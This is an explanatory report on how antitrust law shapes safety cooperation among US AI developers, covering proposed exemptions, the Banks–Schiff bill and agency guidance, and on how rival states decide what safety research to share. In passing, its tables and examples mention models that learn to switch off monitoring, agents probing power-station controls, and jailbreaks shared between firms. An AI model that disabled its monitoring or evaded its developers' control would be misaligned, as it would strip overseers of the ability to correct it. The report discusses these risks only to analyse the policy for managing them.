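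An exemption is a law that protects certain conduct from antitrust claims. In guidance, the enforcement agencies explain how they read existing law, but their reading doesn't bind courts, states or private parties. An article by lawyers on Mondaq illustrates the difference with an FTC statement of January 2025 on workers who organise. The FTC could explain how it understood an exemption that Congress had already passed, but it couldn't create a new one for workers or AI companies.

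### The case for new protection

Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies from lawful cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that even if most safety projects would survive in court, a company under commercial pressure may decide that the risk of a case outweighs the benefits.

Suppose a company would gain $200,000 by warning its rivals of a jailbreak, because the warning makes an industry-wide scandal slightly less likely. Its lawyers put the chance of losing an antitrust case over the warning at 1 in 1,000 and the cost at $500 million. The expected loss is $500,000, so the company keeps quiet. If 40 per cent of the risk comes from the federal agencies, a reassuring statement from them that removed their share would cut the expected loss to $300,000, which is still more than the gain. A law that removed nine-tenths of the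 whole risk would cut it to $50,000, and the company would send the warning. These numbers are invented, and real lawyers would probably rate a simple jailbreak warning as safer than this.

Just Security adds that antitrust questions often depend on detailed facts, and that busy researchers may not ask for permission if doing so requires a legal review. Start-ups have fewer lawyers to ask. Business review letters and FTC advisory opinions often take months.

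That delay matters less for a standing arrangement such as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, since one favourable letter would help with every later warning. It matters more when several companies want to respond together to something unexpected, such as a new model's ability to hack into power stations.

The companies want different things. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help it work out whether and how AI companies can collaborate on safety standards, according to Felstead. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least enable them with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by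 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them slow down together.

OpenAI disagrees, at least about its current work. Sam Altman replied to Amodei that the companies needn't wait for an exemption or legislation to start. A few days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind required no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Those talks seem to be about safety work, so Lehane's answer doesn't settle whether the companies could lawfully agree on pace. OpenAI also has an obvious reason to say the talks are legal, since it is already taking part in them.

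### The case against

Antitrust officials appointed by both parties have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chairman, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", a business term for keeping competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits.

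The two requests are compatible, since a company might want binding rules eventually and permission to coordinate until they exist. But that would justify only a temporary exemption. Ferguson's worry is also reasonable, because if the largest developers could write a common rule without antitrust risk and then persuade the government to impose it on everyone, smaller rivals would have no say in the rule and no way to challenge it in court.

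Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, argued that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". This is a good argument for punishing individual companies that release unsafe models. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and a fine wouldn't undo it.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. If he is right, an exemption would protect only collaboration that isn't legitimate. Just Security replies that legal clarity is valuable by itself. It concedes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may not have changed much about what companies were allowed to do, but argues that the Act made them far more certain of what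 was allowed.

Most of the unnamed antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance. One feared that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. Companies may find that flexibility less attractive, since the agencies withdrew their last guidelines without replacing them. Another expert thought the developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to keep people safe, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance. Only one or two were open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

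*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS (*Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

Just Security argues that legal protection would also help small developers, since they can least afford lengthy legal reviews. But this applies only to developers that are invited to cooperate, and an exemption wouldn't oblige Google or OpenAI to warn a start-up about anything. Congress could make fair access a condition of the protection, which would answer much of the objection that an exemption would help large companies shut out competitors.

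### Has antitrust law stopped any particular exchange?

The best evidence that companies need an exemption is Chris Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns had kept the Frontier Model Forum's members from discussing how to counter adversarial distillation. His testimony is specific, and he was in a position to know. But he represents companies that would benefit from legal protection, and three of them were reportedly exchanging signs of copying through the Forum by April. Antitrust law seems to have limited this exchange without preventing it. The companies also might not have agreed on a joint response even if they had felt free to discuss one.

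The other evidence is weaker. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns for limiting cooperation, but outsiders can't check these accounts. It acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. Its two contributors have a stake in the matter, as they disclose, because their Law Reform Institute drafted a proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors of the bill now before Congress.

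In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers were unlikely to allow much cooperation between ordinary employees. The agencies then withdrew their existing guidelines. Within nine months, six companies had signed the Forum's agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic had published their tests of each other's models. The prediction was too pessimistic, although legal caution may be one reason the Forum took about a year to work out its agreement.

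Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models for fear of attracting regulators. Neither company gave that reason, and a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice just as well. In 2026 they reportedly came close to agreeing on a second round, which was also limited to commercial models. Such tests carry little antitrust risk, so something else probably prevented the second round.

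The subscribers' lawsuit is stronger evidence that companies take a legal risk even by talking about a slowdown. Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the Los Angeles Times article, reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies mentioned the pressure not to slow down alone and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Such appeals are usually lawful, but a lawyer who sees one quoted in a complaint may well tell staff to sign fewer of them.

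The Frontier Model Forum could help settle the question by publishing how many cyber warnings and how many biological warnings its members share, which it hasn't done. The 2015 cyber law protects cyber warnings much more clearly than biological ones, so if antitrust law were the main obstacle, members should be sharing cyber warnings more freely. The comparison would be rough, since companies may find more cyber jailbreaks to report.

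### Which remedy would cover what?

| Remedy | Warnings about jailbreaks and attackers | Shared tests and standards | Joint delays and slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | Safer from federal action, but not from private or state lawsuits | The same | Probably not covered |
| Statutory safe harbour for AI threat information | Covered | Covered only if the law defines threat information broadly | Not covered |
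| Banks–Schiff bill | Covered for listed risks | Tests for listed risks probably covered, certification of auditors less clearly | Covered for listed risks, after notice to the Justice Department |
| Talks convened by government | Lower risk, no immunity | Lower risk, no immunity | Little protection |
| Statutory exemption for slowing down | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Covered within its conditions |

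#### New guidelines

In February, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new collaboration guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others urged them to address AI security, according to Just Security. The guidelines also have to cover every other industry and newer problems such as pricing algorithms, so AI safety may get only a few paragraphs.

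Just Security suggests that the agencies could instead issue a separate statement on AI, like their 2014 statement on cyber threats. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, alluded to the 2014 statement in September when he suggested that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. The agencies do not appear to have issued either the statement or the guidance by early December.

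Woodward also offered a quicker route, saying that any frontier AI company with an antitrust concern could come to the department and "they would get a meeting". A meeting is a good way to find out which projects worry officials, but it protects a company much less than a published letter does. Woodward's successor may also take a different view. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division.

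Ferguson may be more open to guidelines than to an exemption. Felstead points out that Ferguson voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines. New guidelines would be most useful for jailbreak warnings, joint research and open standards, but they would not stop a subscriber from suing over a slowdown.

#### A safe harbour for threat information

Felstead proposes that Congress add AI explicitly to the 2015 cyber law, or pass a similar law for risks from frontier models. Companies could then share a jailbreak for making biological viruses as confidently, in legal terms, as they share a malware warning. They would also have protection against private lawsuits, which guidelines can't provide.

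A safe harbour that covers only information sharing would not cover the joint action that often follows a warning. Three companies might learn from one another's records that they have the same suspicious customer. If they then agreed to block that customer, or to delay their next models until they had found a way to keep the customer out, they would still be exposed to antitrust claims.

An amendment to the 2015 law would also share that law's uncertain future, since Congress has lately renewed it only for short periods.

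#### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 23 July as S. 5105. According to Just Security, the bill would protect companies that share information, help one another or jointly delay AI development or releases to deal with any of six risks. That is much broader than the defence against Chinese espionage that Banks's office describes in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026).

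| Risk listed in the bill | Invented example of protected cooperation |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran weaponises or steals AI, including by distillation, in a way that significantly threatens national security | Companies compare the accounts that a Chinese developer uses to copy their models |
| AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | One company sends the others a jailbreak that produces instructions for making a virus |
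| Certain serious risks to critical infrastructure | Companies pool reports of agents that probe the controls of power stations |
| People substantially lose the ability to oversee or disable AI | Companies hold back models that have learned to switch off monitoring |
| AI improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above | Companies postpone letting agents design new models without human review |
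| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates one of the risks above, or that one of the four countries directs | One company describes a flaw that would let outsiders copy an entire model |

The bill would also help companies that want to give the government more time with unreleased models. An executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review a model before release. If company A allows 90 days and company B allows 30, B can launch two months earlier. Under the bill, both could agree to allow 90 days if they were addressing a listed risk.

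To be protected, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk, and they would need internal controls on other uses of what they received. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The department could sue to stop a delay, even one made in good faith, if it was reasonably likely to make the listed risks worse. It might do so if a pause would let a Chinese developer take the lead. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026).

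These conditions make the bill harder to abuse but also less reassuring to companies. A company would have to prove its defence, so a subscriber could still sue and force it into an expensive case. The requirement of an exclusive purpose is especially hard to meet when companies cooperate against distillation, because they also have a commercial reason to stop it. A court might accept the commercial benefit as a side effect, or it might decide that the company had two purposes and lost its protection.

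The bill would not cover agreements to slow AI development that aren't tied to one of the six risks. Companies that agreed to slow down only to give society more time to adapt would be as exposed to antitrust liability as they are now. The rule on theft and distillation also covers only four countries, so companies would have less protection when cooperating against a copier elsewhere, unless it posed another listed risk.

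Google, the Software Information Industry Association and the advocacy group Encode AI support the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) sent its version, H.R. 9914, to the Judiciary Committee. The main sponsors of H.R. 9914 are Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat.

The bill's best chance of passing in 2026 was as part of the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that the proposal had been included. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year, before later negotiations, which suggests that it could still be dropped. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff), lawmakers still hoped in late November to pass the defence bill by the end of the year. It is unclear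 whether the defence bill still contains the exemption.

If Congress doesn't pass the exemption through the defence bill or the separate bills, its sponsors will have to start again in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. The proposal could still pass, since it has sponsors in both parties.

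#### Talks convened by government

An official who chairs a meeting can keep competitors off subjects such as launch dates and record what they discuss. Companies could also report separately to an agency, which would combine the reports and send out warnings, so that rivals never saw one another's sensitive information.

The Trump administration already runs something similar for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse managed by the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War, checks reports, removes duplicates and helps software suppliers repair the flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It isn't obviously meant to cover jailbreaks or models that evade their developers' control. A bipartisan bill would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation and bring companies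 together on cyber defence, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

Government involvement doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known of their buying scheme and tacitly approved it. AI companies that agreed to a slowdown during government talks would therefore still need a law to protect them. Their position would be even weaker if officials only told them to reach an agreement among themselves, as the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to do on standards.

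#### An exemption for slowing down

Congress could directly protect companies that agree to slow development. Felstead proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which now excludes agreements that restrict output. The amended law would allow such agreements if companies could show that the restrictions reduced a particular risk, through an open and temporary process that was subject to review. For example, companies might pause work on one type of model for 90 days after an agreed test found a new dangerous ability, and would have to justify any extension.

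An exemption limited to pauses triggered by a safety finding would be narrower than a general permission to slow down, and easier to defend. If the companies chose both the trigger and the length of the pause, they could use a harmless finding as an excuse to delay an expensive launch. An outside body would have to confirm the finding, and someone would have to check that every company had stopped. American companies would also need to satisfy the European Commission, because a US exemption wouldn't protect them under EU law.

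Congress could avoid the need for an exemption by ordering the slowdown itself. OpenAI has backed a federal framework for AI from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who also sponsor the House version of the Banks–Schiff bill. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well. Common safeguards would stop a company from gaining an advantage by skipping them, but they wouldn't limit how fast companies build new models.

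## How do companies' tests for what can be shared differ from those used between states?

American AI companies can warn one another that a model could help someone make a weapon, but antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to slow down. Rival governments can lawfully agree to limit a dangerous technology, but they guard what they know about weapons. A company that tells a rival too much may lose sales or break the law, while a state may lose a military advantage.

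### The companies' tests

No AI company has published a list of tests that information must pass before the company shares it with a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum has come closest by explaining what it wanted its information-sharing agreement to protect. The table combines those explanations with inferences from what the companies share and hold back.

| Question | Why a company would ask it | Basis |
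|---|---|---|
| Does the information help defence more than competition? | A rival that blocks more attacks takes few customers, but one with a better product may take many | Inferred from the agreement's categories and covered uses |
| Does it reveal trade secrets? | The company paid for its methods and wants to keep the benefit | The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property |
| Is it competitively sensitive? | The exchange could break antitrust law | The Forum says its arrangements ensure antitrust compliance |
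| Can a contract limit how the recipient uses it? | The company can then send details that it would otherwise leave out | Inferred from the agreement's limits on use |
| Would one company's failure harm the others? | The company then has a selfish reason to prevent a rival's accident | Inferred from the Forum's focus on the most serious risks |

Trade secrets and competitively sensitive information are easy to confuse because a company would normally keep both from its rivals. The trade-secret test protects a company from giving a rival an advantage, such as a cheaper training method. The antitrust test protects customers, who lose when two companies exchange launch dates, even if both companies gain by no longer having to worry about a surprise.

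Contracts make trade secrets much easier to share than competitively sensitive information. A company can let a rival use a secret method for safety testing only. But two companies can't make an exchange of launch dates lawful just by promising to use the dates for safety.

Defence and competition are not always separate, because the companies also exchange signs of distillation, and blocking copiers protects their sales. But this protects all of them and doesn't help any one take customers from another. The companies may care less about whether information has commercial value than about whether it would give one of them an advantage over the rest.

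The question about shared harm explains why the companies concentrate on catastrophes, which could discredit the whole industry.

### Four risks of cooperating with a rival state

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Americans benefited too, because an unauthorised explosion could have started a war. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A company that warns a rival about a jailbreak without asking for anything in return reasons in much the same way.

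*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and then sets out four risks of working with a rival on AI safety research. It focuses mainly on the United States and China.

Sharing safety research risks making AI more capable everywhere. For example, developers make models safer using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, but this can also improve the model's performance. A government that wants to be the only one with a new ability would be reluctant to share research that might produce it.

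Another risk is that cooperation helps the rival catch up. Suppose country A's best model scores 100 on a test of some strategic ability and country B's scores 80. A joint discovery that adds 10 points to both leaves the gap at 20 but raises the best model to 110. If A instead shares a technique it already uses, its model stays at 100 while B's rises to 90, which halves the gap. A government could object to either the stronger model or the narrower gap.

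Cooperation can also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know how the grid works and where it is weak. A government is unlikely to share that information with a rival, even if the study would be very useful.

Finally, a partner could use the cooperation to cause harm. It might hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use, or divert shared computers to another purpose.

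### Which research is safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research for these risks. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as safety frameworks and standard definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes testing software and shared computers. Evaluations are tests of a model's abilities and safety.

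| Research area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

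Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperating on verification mechanisms and protocols is less challenging for rivals than cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. They don't advise rivals to avoid the more challenging areas altogether, and they rate no risk higher than moderate.

#### Verification mechanisms

Verification suits rivals because it usually only confirms or refutes a claim that someone has already made. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verifier needs to check only that claim, whereas an evaluator might try to find out everything the data contained, which could reveal much more.

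Rivals can limit what a check reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each government knew beforehand how much the others could see. A check on AI could similarly reveal the total computing power a developer used in a training run without revealing the model's design.

Developing such checks still carries some risk. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre might notice how its security works. A country could also sabotage the check itself. If two governments jointly wrote software to count chips, one could hide a flaw that makes 10,000 chips look like 1,000, then break an agreement while appearing to keep it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

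#### Protocols

Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Governments can also leave out the sensitive parts, for example by agreeing that developers should test for biological risks without specifying how. The main danger is political, because states and companies have often used international standards to promote their own interests, and officials could let politics override the science.

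#### Sensitive evaluations

Evaluations for dangerous abilities are harder to share because good ones contain expert knowledge. A realistic test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon focuses on the difficult steps, so a rival could learn from the questions which problems to solve. The rival could also use the results to measure its progress if it wanted a model with that ability.

Testers also use techniques to get the best performance out of a model. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A government that shares its testing techniques could therefore help a rival improve its models.

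Less sensitive evaluations avoid most of these problems. Rivals could work together on tests for false or biased content, or on ways to tell when a model has seen the test questions in training. They could also share general testing software, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, while each keeps its own questions secret.

#### What the ratings leave out

The ratings are reasoned judgments, not measurements. They cover only the risks of cooperation, because Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits to later research. The companies' question of whether one company's failure harms the others is about benefits, so it has no counterpart among the four risks.

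Cooperating on a low-risk topic may therefore achieve little. Two governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident and be no safer unless they also reported incidents to each other. Cooperating on verification is more useful, since neither government is likely to accept a limit on AI without a way to check that the other is keeping to it.

### Later research and the talks of 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, called the idea "areas of mutual interest" and defined these as research and information that developers would share widely out of self-interest. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) defined them more cautiously, as work on which developers have little to lose by collaborating. They compared this to Boeing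 and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety.

Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to both companies and countries, except where sensitive intellectual property is involved. Their first example is risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer has to act. They also recommend research on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing proprietary information.

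Companies and countries can both ask whether they have little to lose by sharing, but the answer depends on the rival. Anthropic would lose little by giving Google a test for biological weapons. The United States could lose much more by giving the same test to China, if China's army learned from it. Bengio and colleagues also want shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data. Such a filter could be as sensitive as a test, because anyone who reads it can see which material experts consider dangerous.

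*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents to see whether the two countries have the same concerns. It found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy, with strong agreement, for example, that users need to know how AI systems work.

The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the most important American ones, is no longer in force. A shared worry is also only a starting point, since two governments that both fear AI-designed viruses may refuse to discuss the details because of that fear.

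#### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Before their next meeting in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

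Testing practices are closer to protocols than to the tests themselves, so this plan fits what Bucknall and colleagues recommend. But the governments could easily end up sharing sensitive information. An American official can safely say that developers should check before release whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not which questions distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one.

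The November summit in Shenzhen ended without a major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that, by China's account, both sides promised to cooperate more on AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that the two governments did not put this in writing. In 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

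Bessent's remarks also show how much relative advantage matters. In May he said he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bucknall and colleagues expected the leading country to hesitate because cooperation might help its rival catch up. A country that feels secure in its lead may worry less about that. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks.

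Bessent added that the United States would build its own best practices and values into the safeguards and then spread them to the rest of the world. Here a state is using standards to promote its interests, which gives China a reason to be wary even of protocols that look harmless.

### Six items under both sets of tests

The table applies both sets of tests to six items. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate jailbreaks, limits on pace or interpretability, which is research that tries to explain what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The cells marked "inferred" apply their four risks to those three items. Most of the companies' answers are also inferences, although the Forum's agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks and abilities related to CBRN weapons.

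| Item | Between US companies | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Share: it helps rivals defend their models and reveals little about how the sender builds its own | Usually withhold until repaired (inferred): the rival's hackers could use it |
| Results of a biological-weapons evaluation | Share under limits on use: all companies face the danger, but the sender should leave out training secrets and launch plans | Usually withhold the details: they could reveal expert knowledge about weapons and ways to get more out of a model |
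| An interpretability method | Depends: share it if it mainly finds dangerous behaviour, but probably not if it also makes models cheaper or better | Depends (inferred): it could make AI more capable everywhere or help the rival catch up |
| A way to verify a rival's compliance | Share if it checks safety practices: an outside body can keep the secrets. Take legal advice if it checks a promise to slow down | Develop together: it can be limited to agreed facts, and open development makes sabotage harder |
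| Practices for protecting model weights | Share general practices: a theft from any company could be dangerous. Keep the details of each company's defences private | Share standards only: details could show the rival's spies how to get in |
| A limit on pace | Don't agree without legal protection: it restricts what the companies compete to supply | Lawful, but hard to accept without verification (inferred): a state that keeps its promise could fall behind one that cheats |

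#### Jailbreaks and biological tests

Much of the difference between companies and states over sharing jailbreaks comes from the time repairs take. Suppose a jailbreak works on both sides' models and each side needs two weeks to fix its own. If an American company warns another immediately, the recipient's engineers have a working attack on the sender's product for those two weeks. Using it to break into someone's computers would probably be a crime. A foreign intelligence agency given the same warning would have much less reason to fear prosecution.

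A state that finds a jailbreak could fix its own models before warning its rival, but the rival's models would be exposed in the meantime. The delay could also endanger the state that kept quiet, because terrorists can use either country's models. The case for a warning is strongest when the jailbreak would be more useful to terrorists than to a government that already has expert weapons scientists.

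Rival states may be able to share the conclusion of a biological test without the evidence. For example, one government could tell the other that a downloadable model gives novices significant help with making a virus. That might persuade the other to restrict the model without learning which questions the testers asked. But a government that doesn't trust the conclusion would want to see the evidence, and a false warning would be an easy way to damage a rival's AI industry.

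#### Interpretability

Interpretability is difficult to classify because one method can have several uses. If researchers found a way to identify the parts of a model that are active when it deceives someone, a monitor could use it to catch deception. The same method might show which parts of the model contribute little, so the developer could remove them and sell a cheaper product.

Companies could share the method for use in monitoring and forbid its use in product development, although they would have trouble detecting cheating. Rival states would probably have to assume that the other side would use it for everything. If the states published it openly, neither would gain an exclusive advantage, but AI might still become more capable everywhere.

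#### Protecting model weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together on common security standards and on ways for outsiders to check that the weights are protected without seeing them. Countries already cooperate on encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret.

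However, a state may want its rival's AI models to be secure against criminals but not against the state's own spies. Good security works against both, so a government that helps its rival protect dangerous models loses some chances to spy on them. The United States accepted a similar trade-off when it helped the Soviet Union prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, although spying on AI models may be more valuable to it than an unsecured Soviet bomb was.

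#### Compliance and pace

Companies and states may be able to use the same technology to check a rival's compliance. A chip that keeps a tamper-resistant record of its own use, for example, could show that either a company or a country had stayed within a limit. For American companies, the legal risk depends on the promise being checked. Checking that every company had tested its models for biological risks would raise few antitrust concerns, but a check that they had all stopped training could become evidence of an illegal agreement.

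A piece in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, despite the antitrust risk. A pause between states is legally straightforward, but they would have to rely on verification for their security.

### How far the contrast holds

US companies have more freedom than rival states to share information about weapons-related abilities, but it isn't clear how much they use that freedom. The Forum hasn't said how often, if ever, its members exchange the results of biological tests.

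The companies also have less sensitive knowledge to protect than governments do. Much of the most sensitive knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, which is why the Forum left weapons design out of its work on nuclear threats. A company can tell a rival that its model solved 60 per cent of a set of virology problems, whereas a government laboratory may know which of those problems matter most to someone building a weapon. Some of the difference between their tests therefore comes from what companies and governments know, rather than from how they decide what to share.

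States that trust each other can also share sensitive tests. For example, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Allied governments can share much more than hostile ones, so commercial rivals are better contrasted with military rivals than with states in general.

Scientists in countries hostile to each other also cooperate more than their governments do. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although American researchers write most of those papers without foreign colleagues. Published papers are usually less sensitive than a government's weapons tests, so scientists can often work together without revealing secrets.

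The United States and China could lawfully agree to slow AI development, but they have not done so. Chan told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and Trump opposes global rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. At least one of the two governments doesn't want a slowdown, whereas the leaders of several AI companies want one but face legal obstacles.

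An agreement between governments could remove the companies' legal problem, but a promise between the president and Xi would not be enough by itself. Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring American companies to follow the agreement.

### Why companies and states use different tests

#### A common jurisdiction

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American companies and answer to the same courts. If one of them used a rival's jailbreak to hack the rival's customers, the police could investigate and the victims could sue. Deliberate sabotage is therefore a much smaller worry for companies than for states, which have no police or courts with comparable powers above them.

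That protection doesn't cover everything the companies fear. An engineer who quietly uses a rival's idea is much harder to prosecute than one who hacks a customer, so the companies' tests focus on trade secrets and competition rather than on attacks.

#### Enforceable contracts

A company can ask a court to enforce a contract, while a state that believes it was cheated usually has to retaliate or walk away. Suppose company B could earn $30 million by misusing a warning from company A, and would owe A $100 million if A could prove it. Misuse stops being profitable once the chance that A can prove it exceeds 30 per cent. If no court could order B to pay, and B would lose only A's future warnings, worth $20 million to it, B would gain by cheating even if it were certain to be caught.

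States can impose penalties, such as trade sanctions, that are far worse than the loss of a few warnings. But sanctions hurt both sides, so a rival may doubt that a government would impose them over a misused safety test. Rival states therefore rely more on choosing information that would do little harm if misused.

It isn't public whether members of the Frontier Model Forum can sue one another under their agreement, but the binding contract that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly came close to signing suggests that at least some companies want commitments they can enforce.

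#### Antitrust law

Antitrust law assumes that rivalry between companies usually benefits the public, whereas arms control assumes that rivalry between states can be dangerous. Companies that agree to a joint limit can therefore appear to be forming a cartel, even if the same limit would seem responsible in a treaty between states.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on a goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. They suggest that protocols suit coordination between governments because protocols are less technical. For companies, coordination may carry more legal risk than collaboration. Building a safety test together usually carries little antitrust risk, but agreeing on a slower pace and then carrying it out separately carries a great deal.

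#### National security

Governments also have to protect secrets that companies don't own, such as weapons research and weaknesses in power grids and water systems. A company loses money when it shares a commercial secret but may be able to recover some of it in court, whereas a government that reveals how to attack its own power grid can't take back the information.

National security can also limit what companies share. Export controls, one of the legal risks listed in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, so an exchange that poses no problem between two offices in California could need a government licence if the recipient were in Beijing.

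### When the rival is a foreign company

Both the companies' and the states' tests apply when American companies deal with Chinese ones. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange signs of distillation. Doing so protects their sales and makes it harder for a rival state to catch up.

Anthropic goes further and decides who gets access partly by nationality. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, said Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to bar access both from restricted regions such as China and by companies anywhere that are majority-owned from those regions. A majority Chinese-owned firm in Singapore would be refused even if its plans were harmless. This is closer to how states reason than to the companies' usual questions about trade secrets and customers. Anthropic has also argued that democracies should lead in AI and avoid making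 it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

This policy reduces the risk of helping a foreign military, but it could leave safety gaps. If an American company found that a Chinese model gave dangerous help with biology, it would have a good safety reason to warn the developer. But the Forum's channel includes no Chinese developers, and the warning might reveal how the American company tests its own models.

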